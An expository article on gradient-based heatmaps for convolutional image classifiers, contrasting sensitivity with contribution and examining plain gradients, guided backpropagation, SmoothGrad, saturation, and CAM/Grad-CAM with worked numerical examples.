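# Gradient-based visualisation of convolutional networks, its bias toward strong activations, and contribution-based attribution

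## What a heatmap of an image classifier is meant to show

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one number for each category on a fixed list, such as "boat", "rooster" or "greyhound". These numbers don't show which parts of the photograph produced them. A heatmap, laid over the photograph, is meant to show this by scoring each location's importance to one category. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives a typical example, in which a network classifies an image as "boat" and the heatmap colours the highest-scoring pixels red.

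The word "importance" has at least three meanings here, and a heatmap that is right under one can be quite wrong under another. Telling these meanings apart requires a rough idea of how the network computes a score from pixels.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a block of 150,528 numbers (three colour values per pixel). The first layer applies a set of filters to this block. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3 for each colour. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), then slides the filter along and repeats. Each filter produces one grid of numbers. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right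 gives a large number at an edge where bright turns to dark, and roughly zero on plain sky.

Each number then goes through a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. What comes out is the activation of that unit, and the whole grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, use a notation that will be handy later. Write $m_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ in one layer and $w_{ij}$ for the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next. Then unit $j$ receives the amount $z_{ij} = m_i w_{ij}$ from unit $i$, and its own activation is

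$$m_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i m_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

So every input to a unit supplies a definite amount, activation times weight, and before the ReLU those amounts simply add.

Pooling layers shrink the feature maps, usually by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. The next convolutional layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of shrunken maps. After several rounds the maps are coarse, and each unit draws on a large area of the photograph. Units in early layers respond to edges and colours, and units in late layers to textures and parts of objects. VGG-16, a network from the University of Oxford used in many heatmap experiments, has 13 convolutional layers. Its last feature maps before the final pooling measure only 14 by 14, so each entry corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

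At the end come one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The final layer has one unit per category, and the output of that unit is the class score $S_c$, also known as the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Explanations usually start from the score $S_c$ rather than the probability $p_c$. The probability of "dog" also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so a pixel could raise it by lowering the score for "cat", without adding to the score for "dog".

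### The gradient and the backward pass

The partial derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the input value $x_i$ changes a little and all other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the inputs. Slightly increasing a pixel value would raise the score if its entry in the gradient is positive and lower the score if the entry is negative.

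One could estimate the gradient by brute force: nudge one input, run the network again, note the difference, and do this 150,528 times. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies the gradients for training, gets the same list from a single sweep. It starts at the class score and works back one layer at a time by the chain rule, which Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, write for two neighbouring layers $k-1$ and $k$ as

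$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i^{(k-1)}} = \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_j^{(k)}} \, \frac{\partial x_j^{(k)}}{\partial x_i^{(k-1)}}.$$

The last factor is the weight for a convolutional or fully connected layer. For a ReLU, it is 1 where the incoming value was positive and 0 where it was negative. For max pooling, it is 1 for the largest entry in each block and 0 for the others. The sweep therefore takes one forward run, to find which units were on, and one backward run. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) counts this as an advantage of gradient methods, because one or a few passes give a value for every input at once.

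The gradient describes how the score behaves only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image, as a toy network shows. A hidden unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, and the score is $S = 3h$. At $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $h = 3$ and $S = 9$, and the gradient is 6 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. If $x_2$ rises to 5, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off and both entries of the gradient are zero. Yet raising $x_1$ from 2 to 3 would then switch the unit on and lift the score from 0 to 3.

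As long as the same units stay on and the same entries are the largest in their pooling blocks, a network made of these layers is exactly a linear function of its input, $S_c = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b$, and the coefficients $\mathbf{w}$ are the gradient. A linear score with two inputs is therefore a fair example for comparing the meanings of "importance".

### Sensitivity and contribution

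Take the score $y = 2a + 0.1b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 50$, so that $y = 7$.

| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 50 |
| Gradient (change in $y$ per unit of input) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Contribution (gradient × value) | 2 | 5 |
| Share of the score | 29% | 71% |

Input $a$ is twenty times as important as $b$ by gradient, but $b$ is two and a half times as important as $a$ by contribution. Both rows are correct. The gradient is the right measure for deciding which input to adjust by one unit, and the contribution is the right measure for explaining where the 7 came from. *BALANCE* (2023), on tracing the causes of anomalies in monitored systems, notes that an input to a linear model with a large coefficient and a small value adds little to the total, so high sensitivity does not imply high contribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficient a global attribution,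 since it is the same for every input to the model, and the coefficient times the value a local one.

Sensitivity and contribution also differ in their units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output. The gradient therefore changes when an input is rescaled. If $b$ is recorded in units fifty times as large, its value becomes 1 and its coefficient 5. The gradient now puts $b$ ahead of $a$, by 5 to 2, although nothing about the system has changed. The contributions stay at 2 and 5. However, contributions depend on where zero lies. If $b$ is measured from 40 upwards, its value becomes 10 and the score becomes $2a + 0.1b + 4$. Now $b$ contributes 1, $a$ contributes 2, and a constant of 4 belongs to neither. The shift leaves the gradient unchanged.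 Pixels all share one scale, so units hardly matter at the input of a classifier, but they do matter between the feature maps inside the network, whose typical activations can differ a great deal. The choice of zero matters everywhere, since somebody has to decide whether "no input" means a black pixel, a grey one or something else.

A sensitivity map of an image marks the pixels whose alteration would change the score. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe them as the pixels that need the least change for the greatest effect. A common formula squares the derivative, $R_i = (\partial S_c/\partial x_i)^2$. Montavon and colleagues point out that these values add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures the steepness of the score rather than its value. In their example of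 a car detector, sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, but the user may have wanted to know what makes it a car.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a more vivid example, in which a network correctly classifies a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The sensitivity map marks pixels in the flowers. This is reasonable because repainting those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and so probably raise the score. But yellow flowers are not evidence that a rooster is present. This explanation is a plausible reading of one heatmap, and the paper does not test it by repainting the flowers.

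A contribution map divides the class score among the pixel values. In the simplest version, the share of a pixel value is the derivative times the value, $R_i = x_i \, \partial S_c/\partial x_i$, as in the table. For a ReLU network without biases, these shares add up exactly to the class score, as Montavon and colleagues show. With biases, some part of the score is left over, like the constant of 4 above. Because the shares are amounts of one quantity, their sums are meaningful in a way that sums of squared derivatives are not. We can add the shares of a pixel's three colour values to get one number for the pixel, or add the shares of all the pixels in a region to get a total for that region.

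Reviews often blur this distinction by saying that a gradient map shows the "contributions" of the pixels, and the 2022 survey of attribution methods does so in the same passage that explains backpropagation. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give a good reason to treat the two kinds of map as measures of different quantities rather than as better and worse estimates of one true importance. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations, a quarter of a time unit ahead. Because the equations are known, they could derive the correct sensitivity and the correct attribution from them, independently of the network. The two references differed, and the families of methods turned out to measure different things. The network was also an excellent forecaster ($R^2 = 0.9999$), yet its explanations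 could be furthest from the physical references where its forecasts were best. Forecasting numbers from three inputs is very different from classifying a photograph, and an image class such as "rooster" has no known governing equations, but the distinction between the two quantities still applies because it is a matter of definition.

### Whether the marked pixels belong to the object

People also tend to judge heatmaps by a third standard, often without saying so, which is whether the map covers the object. This is convenient because a person can outline a dog by hand, but not the evidence the network used. Nam and colleagues, for instance, scored their heatmaps partly by their overlap with hand-made outlines of the object.

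A heatmap that covers the whole object shows what contributed to the class score only if the network draws that score from the whole object and nothing else. According to Grün and colleagues, the early gradient maps make a similar assumption, that an object's pixels contribute more to its class score than the pixels of unrelated things. This is often true, but a network may recognise a boat largely by the water around it, and a faithful map then has to mark the water. If the network recognises a dog by its snout alone, the map has to leave the rest of the dog blank.

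The same measurement can be used to study a network or to judge a heatmap method. It compares the total contribution inside a box around the object with the total outside it. Montavon and colleagues describe this ratio as a way to learn how much a network relies on an object's surroundings, so a large outside total is a finding about the network. When researchers use the ratio to rank heatmap methods, a large outside total counts against the method. These two interpretations can't both be right for the same image, and the ratio doesn't help to choose between them.

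In *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020) are more explicit than most about what a heatmap is meant to show. They distinguish the pixels that most affect the classification from those the network identifies as belonging to the class, and say their method is meant to show the latter. However, "affect" can still mean either sensitivity or contribution.

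It can be hard to tell from a heatmap what a network used to classify an image. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a photograph of ramen that VGG-16 labels "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. A smoothed gradient map marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on the last feature maps, marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Perhaps the network used the eggs and chopsticks, or perhaps the shape of the bowl with some of its contents. The chapter concludes that there is no ground truth to show which explanation is right. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) argues that heatmaps show where a model draws its evidence but not what that evidence is. Fel also reports that in tests with real users, heatmaps helped to expose biases in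 simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

### The claim about small, strongly responding regions

Recent papers still sort heatmap methods much as older ones did. *EVO-LRP* (2025) separates gradient-based from attribution-based methods, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) contrasts maps that start from local sensitivity with methods that redistribute the prediction score backward through the network. This division often comes with the claim that gradient methods favour compact regions where the network responds strongly and miss much of the remaining evidence. According to the same claim, methods that redistribute the score under a conservation rule, which requires the shares in each layer to add up to the same total, correct this fault and show importance more objectively.

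The claim seems plausible at first. Gradients have no fixed total, so a few steep entries can dominate the picture when it is rescaled for display, whereas a conserving method has to account for the entire score. An early comparison partly supports the claim. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) found that layer-wise relevance propagation, the best-known conserving method, captured more global features than sensitivity maps, which looked close to random on two collections of scene photographs. But the relevance maps were also sparser, and the sensitivity maps were noisy and scattered rather than compact.

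The papers closest to the claim also attribute the bias to more than gradients. Gur and colleagues, who coined the term "saliency bias" for the pull toward the strongest activations, attribute it to existing methods in general. Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, observe that highly activated neurons always receive "the lion's share of relevance", the quantity that the conserving methods distribute. Nam and Lee describe the same tendency in methods derived from layer-wise relevance propagation.

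In the linear example $y = 2a + 0.1b$, the gradient is the same whether $b$ is 50 or 5,000. The contribution of $b$ grows in proportion to its value, so only the contribution directly gives a higher score to a larger activation.

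## Gradients traced back to the pixels

In 2013 and 2014, three groups published methods for sending a signal from a unit deep inside a network back to the pixels. All three methods start with an ordinary forward pass, go back through the same filters, and handle convolution and max pooling in the same way. They differ in which parts of the signal they pass back through a ReLU, and this largely determines whether the final picture looks like noise or like a line drawing of the photograph.

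### The plain gradient map

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) rank the pixels of an image by the size of their entries in $w$, the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. Near the image, the score is roughly a linear function of the pixel values with these entries as coefficients (a first-order Taylor expansion), and they treat pixels with larger coefficients as more important. A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 gets the value 0.9.

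Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the score from pixels that would lower it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train most of these classifiers. They suspect that the sign depends too much on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, and a white ball on a darker background a positive one.

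Simonyan and colleagues expected the marked pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required entries to draw a box around the object. They did not rely on thresholding the map alone, because they thought it "might capture only the most discriminative part of an object". Instead they took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. Entries could name five classes per image. Their boxes were wrong 46.4% of the time, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, had been trained with location labels. The map can evidently find objects without training on their locations, though the segmentation also contributed to this result.

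### Three rules for the ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular unit in the middle of the network. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the layers in reverse. It keeps one activation, sets all others in that layer to zero, and then repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum of its pooling block was, using positions ("switches") recorded during the forward pass. Rectifying sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that since activations after a ReLU are never negative, their reconstruction shouldn't be either. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

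Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet's backward pass is nearly a gradient computation. Backpropagation also convolves with the flipped filter at a convolutional layer, and the switches do the same job as the derivative of max pooling. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Let $z$ be the value that entered the ReLU in the forward run (the pre-activation) and $r$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The plain gradient passes $r$ if $z > 0$ and 0 otherwise, while the deconvnet passes $r$ if $r > 0$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of $z$.

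Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, applies both conditions at once. Here are the three rules for a layer of three units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation $z$ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal from above $r$ | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Plain gradient passes | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0 | 4 | 5 |
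| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 1 was on, and its signal of −2 means that a higher activation would lower the score. The plain gradient keeps this information, but the other two rules discard it. Unit 2 was off, so a slight change in its input would not have affected anything above it, yet the deconvnet still passes the 4 back.

Springenberg and colleagues developed the combined rule because their network had no max pooling, and hence no switches, and the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure from its higher layers. In guided backpropagation, the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs from the forward run provides the image-specific information that the switches used to provide. To compare the methods on equal terms, they also added max pooling to the trained network and, as a control, used a second network that had max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation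 gave the cleaner pictures in both networks. They state that neither method computes a true gradient.

A small example shows how far guided backpropagation and the deconvnet can depart from the gradient. Let $S = h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, and let both inputs equal 1. Both units are active and $S = 2 - 1 = 1$. Near this point $x_1$ cancels out and $S = x_2$, so the gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal that reaches $h_2$ because it is −1. Only the signal through $h_1$ is left, and it gives both inputs a value of 1. The deconvnet gives the same result, so both methods make a pixel whose effects cancel look as influential as the pixel that determines the score.

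In a deep network the deletion happens at every layer. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method to explain how a network detects that a photograph is upside down, points out that a pixel therefore stands out only if some path connects it to the output on which every unit is active and every partial derivative is positive. The resulting map omits evidence against a class and has many more pixels with a value of exactly zero than a plain gradient map, which is a good part of why the pictures look so clean.

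### Why plain gradients look noisy

Plain gradient maps tend to be speckled, with bright pixels clustered loosely on the object and many stray ones elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle may be accurate and that the score may really depend on scattered pixels. They also offer another explanation, that the derivative fluctuates sharply with very small changes in the input.

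One experiment moved in small steps from an image to a copy with a tiny amount of random noise added. A person can't tell the two end points apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed a great deal, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. A map made at one step would rank that pixel quite differently from a map made a little further along.

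*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) explains where such jumps come from. The researchers wanted to understand why very deep networks are hard to train, so they studied a simple network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembles a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it resembles white noise.

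The reason is a matter of counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output on which every unit is on, and each path adds the product of its weights. Two inputs have similar gradients to the extent that they share such paths. In an untrained network a typical unit is on for half of all inputs, and for a quarter of all pairs it is on for both. So of the units that are on for one input, only half are on for the other as well. Through $L$ layers the shared fraction, and with it the correlation between the two gradients, is

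$$\frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is about one in a thousand for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in residual networks, slow this down a lot. When the network also normalises its activations in each layer, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. With a suitable rescaling Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for a residual network of 100 layers, where a plain network of that depth has practically none.

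The theorem may not carry over directly to heatmaps, because it compares the gradient at different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one image. The two are related because a convolutional network processes a pixel's neighbour roughly as it would process that pixel in a slightly shifted image. But the analysis holds for networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen with training. The direct evidence for trained classifiers is the plot by Smilkov and colleagues, which follows a single pixel.

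### What SmoothGrad averages

If the gradient at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be steadier. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. If the erratic part of the gradient is independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 of them shrinks it about sevenfold and leaves the stable part alone. (Averaging was not entirely new, since Simonyan and colleagues had already averaged each of their maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.)

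As the number of noisy copies grows, the smoothed map approaches the gradient of the average score over all noisy versions of the image, rather than of the original score. Noise of 15% shifts a typical pixel by 38 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is plainly visible. The smoothed map therefore shows how the score responds across a range of grainy versions of the image, which is probably closer to what most users wanted than the response to an imperceptible change.

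Adding random noise to an image can push pixel values outside their possible range. For a black pixel, half of all random shifts go below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024), a later refinement, identifies images with out-of-range values as a source of further noise in the map. It puts the share of this added noise as high as 12.62% and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by inspecting pictures, including 200 chosen at random, because they saw no ground truth to measure against. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of the image and 15% noise beats the plain gradient on all eight measures. On the pointing game, which counts how often the highest value in the map lands on the object, it scores 0.789 against 0.556. The map's maximum sensitivity to small changes in the image drops by about half, from 1.448 to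 0.735. Averaging should make the map more stable almost by construction, and the pointing game tests whether the map finds the object rather than whether the network used it. Still, the gain is too large to be explained by visual preference.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says gradients are so widely used because they take little computation, but SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes fifty times as much. Another option is to smooth the network instead of the map. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps from networks trained on noisy images, and the cleanest when they also averaged the maps afterwards. Fel links 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than their input does, to explanations closer to human reasoning. Both approaches change the network, so they don't explain one already in use.

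### Saturation

Noise is a problem of too much gradient in the wrong places. A gradient can also be zero where an input plainly matters. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

at the point (1, 1). The expression $1 - x_1 - x_2$ is −1, the maximum is 0, and $f = 1$. The ReLU is off, so both derivatives are 0. A gradient map of this function is blank, although setting both inputs to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough on its own to keep the output at 1. Something like this could happen in a photograph in which either of a dog's two ears would do to establish that it has ears. Neither ear then gets a value.

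The deconvnet and guided backpropagation don't help here because both block negative signals, and the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1. SmoothGrad hardly helps either. With inputs that range from 0 to 1 and noise of 15%, $x_1 + x_2$ would have to fall from 2 to below 1, a drop of nearly five standard deviations that happens in about one in a million noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an input that has a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. The usual fix is to compare the image with a reference input instead of relying on the slope at one point.

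### Why guided backpropagation draws edges

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a second way to clean up a gradient map, which is to change the backward pass and leave the image alone. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both do this, and their pictures are far crisper than those produced by averaging. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that the pictures are crisp because these methods partly redraw the input image.

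The argument starts with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with random filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a final layer with random weights $V$. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, the score of class $k$ is

$$S_k = \sum_i \sum_j V_{ij,k}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j).$$

On the way back, the signal painted onto patch $j$ is

$$\sum_i h(V_{ij,k})\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0],$$

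where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the plain gradient, $h$ leaves the weight as it is. For guided backpropagation, $h$ sets negative weights to zero.

Random filters point in all directions. A patch activates the filters that have a positive dot product with it, so each active filter has a component along the patch and a random component perpendicular to it. Guided backpropagation adds these filters using only positive weights. The perpendicular components cancel, the components along the patch accumulate, and the sum is close to the patch. Repeating this for every patch reconstructs the image. The choice of class makes no difference, because any large set of random positive weights gives about the same average.

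Under the plain gradient, half of the weights are negative, so the parts along the patch also cancel and only noise remains. The deconvnet keeps the positive weights but drops the condition that the filter was on. This also leaves noise, because the filters point in all directions. Max pooling prevents this. The largest activation in a pooling block is almost always positive, so the switches restore the missing condition.

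Nie and colleagues tested each step on a photograph of a tabby cat. In an untrained network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. Once they added max pooling, the deconvnet produced the cat as well. Small filters also make the image easier to recover, because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 numbers. They estimated that about a thousand filters at most are enough to recover such a patch well. A fully connected layer has to recover the entire photograph at once. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it did worse than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

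Training changes the gradient image because it turns most of the first layer's filters into edge detectors. Patches without edges activate few of these filters, so they fade from the image. Later layers remove more of the background, leaving mostly outlines and texture, so the result looks like a pencil sketch.

The theory is less rigorous for trained networks. Nie and colleagues compared the weights leading into two randomly picked units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found that their histograms looked alike, and inferred that maps for any two units of that layer should be nearly the same. Similar histograms don't guarantee this, since two units can have the same distribution of weights attached to different features. The measurements are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes and found it far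 smaller for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet than for the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the other two barely changed.

This shows that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet are largely class-insensitive. It is weaker support for the plain gradient than Nie and colleagues suggest, because the plain gradient maps of two classes also differed greatly in their untrained VGG-16, where the maps were pure noise. A map that changes with the class may therefore reflect evidence for the class, or only noise that differs between classes. Smilkov and colleagues had already noticed that guided backpropagation seemed the weakest at separating two objects in the same photograph, but had not determined why.

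### Gradients that the class probabilities don't determine

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object to score gradients on more basic grounds, and their argument takes one line of algebra. Add the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every class score. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = p_c,$$

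the same as before. But the gradient of every score has changed by the gradient of $g$.

Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 3 and "cat" a score of 1, so that the probability of "dog" is 88%. A modified network adds ten times the brightness of the top left pixel to both scores. The probability of "dog" is still 88%, and the two networks also agree on every other photograph. But if the derivatives with respect to the other pixels are all small, the modified network's gradient map for "dog" is a single bright dot in the corner, and its map for "cat" has the same dot. Because the two networks make identical predictions, we can't use those predictions to determine which network's map is right.

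Nobody adds such a function to the scores on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't exclude one, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why score gradients look sensible at all. They point out that $e^{S_c(x)}$ can be read as an unnormalised probability of seeing the image $x$ given the class $c$. The gradient of the score then points toward images that are more typical of the class. On this reading, a gradient map is legible to the extent that the network has learned, as a by-product of training, what dogs look like, so a legible map doesn't necessarily show how the network tells dogs from cats.

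They tested the idea by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pushes this implicit picture of each class closer to the real data. Gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, while pushing the picture away from the data made them worse. The extra term also lowered the network's accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, although a search over settings found versions that lost less.

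Adding $g$ doesn't change the gradient of the training loss, as Srinivas and Fleuret note. It also doesn't change the gradient of the difference between two scores, such as "dog" minus "cat", because $g$ cancels in the subtraction. But explaining that difference means no longer looking at one class in isolation, which was the reason for starting from the score. Methods that distribute the class score are also affected, because $g$ changes the total they distribute.

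### Which pixels these maps over-mark

A plain gradient map overemphasises pixels to which the score happens to be very sensitive at that exact image. A few pixels have derivatives far above the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap all values at the 99th percentile to keep the picture from coming out almost black, as it otherwise may. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1% is about 500 pixels, which need not be adjacent. Guided backpropagation overemphasises edges and texture wherever the convolutional filters respond to them, including the outlines of objects unrelated to the class.

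Neither the ReLU rules nor max pooling favours one compact region with strong activations. The ReLU rules use the pre-activation only as a switch, so a value of 300 has the same effect on the signal as a value of 3. Max pooling does favour stronger activations, because it sends the whole signal back to the largest entry in each block. But it chooses separately in every block, so the selected entries are spread across the feature map.

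The deconvnet pictures of Zeiler and Fergus are compact and show strong activations because each starts from one of the largest activations of a feature map, and a unit in a convolutional layer responds only to a limited patch of the photograph. Neither property comes from the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus also give examples in which the strongest response is a poor guide to the prediction. They slid a grey square over three photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph with people and a dog, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, but covering the dog, not the faces, lowered the probability.

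## Grad-CAM and the concentration on small regions

Unlike the pixel-level methods, Grad-CAM multiplies the gradient by the activation, and its maps tend to show one or two smooth patches over the strongest responses. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this narrowness to the gradient. This claim is easiest to check by starting from class activation mapping, an older method that Grad-CAM generalises and that needs no gradients.

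### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed the fully connected layers from three well-known classifiers and put global average pooling in their place. This operation takes the mean of each feature map, so a grid of 14 by 14 activations becomes one number. A single linear layer then turns the means into class scores. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$ of the last convolutional layer, $Z$ for the number of locations, $w^c_k$ for the weight of channel $k$ in the score of class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. Then

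$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \sum_{i,j} \Big( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The second form adds the same terms in a different order, so that each bracket contains one location's total contribution to the score. The grid of these contributions, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is the class activation map (CAM). Zhou and colleagues leave out the constant $1/Z$, which doesn't change the picture. They also set the bias to zero because it had almost no effect on classification. The values in their map therefore add up to the whole score, which makes it a contribution map that obeys conservation.

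The rebuilt networks have to be retrained, and they classify a little worse. VGG's top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the network's top prediction is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the loss.

### From class weights to gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps of this kind from networks as they are. Their method runs the backward pass from the class score to the last convolutional layer and stops there. It averages the derivatives of each channel over all locations, which gives one weight per channel:

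$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which still has to be enlarged. Boxes drawn from these maps were about as good as those from CAM. On VGG networks, the top-1 localisation error, the share of images for which the predicted class or the box is wrong, was 56.51% for Grad-CAM, 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues.

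Suppose the network already ends in average pooling and one linear layer. The derivative of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is then $w^c_k/Z$ at every location, so its average, the weight $\alpha^c_k$, is also $w^c_k/Z$. The map before the ReLU is therefore exactly the grid of brackets above, and its entries sum to $S_c - b_c$. The score is a linear function of these activations, so gradient times value equals contribution, as in the linear example $y = 2a + 0.1b$.

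This case is common. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks that end this way. For all of them, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is both a gradient method and a conserving method. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) object that gradients measure local sensitivity rather than causal contribution, and that they can vanish or saturate. This objection is fair for VGG-16, where fully connected layers with ReLUs follow the last convolutional layer, but it doesn't apply where only an average and a linear layer follow, because the gradient there is the same everywhere.

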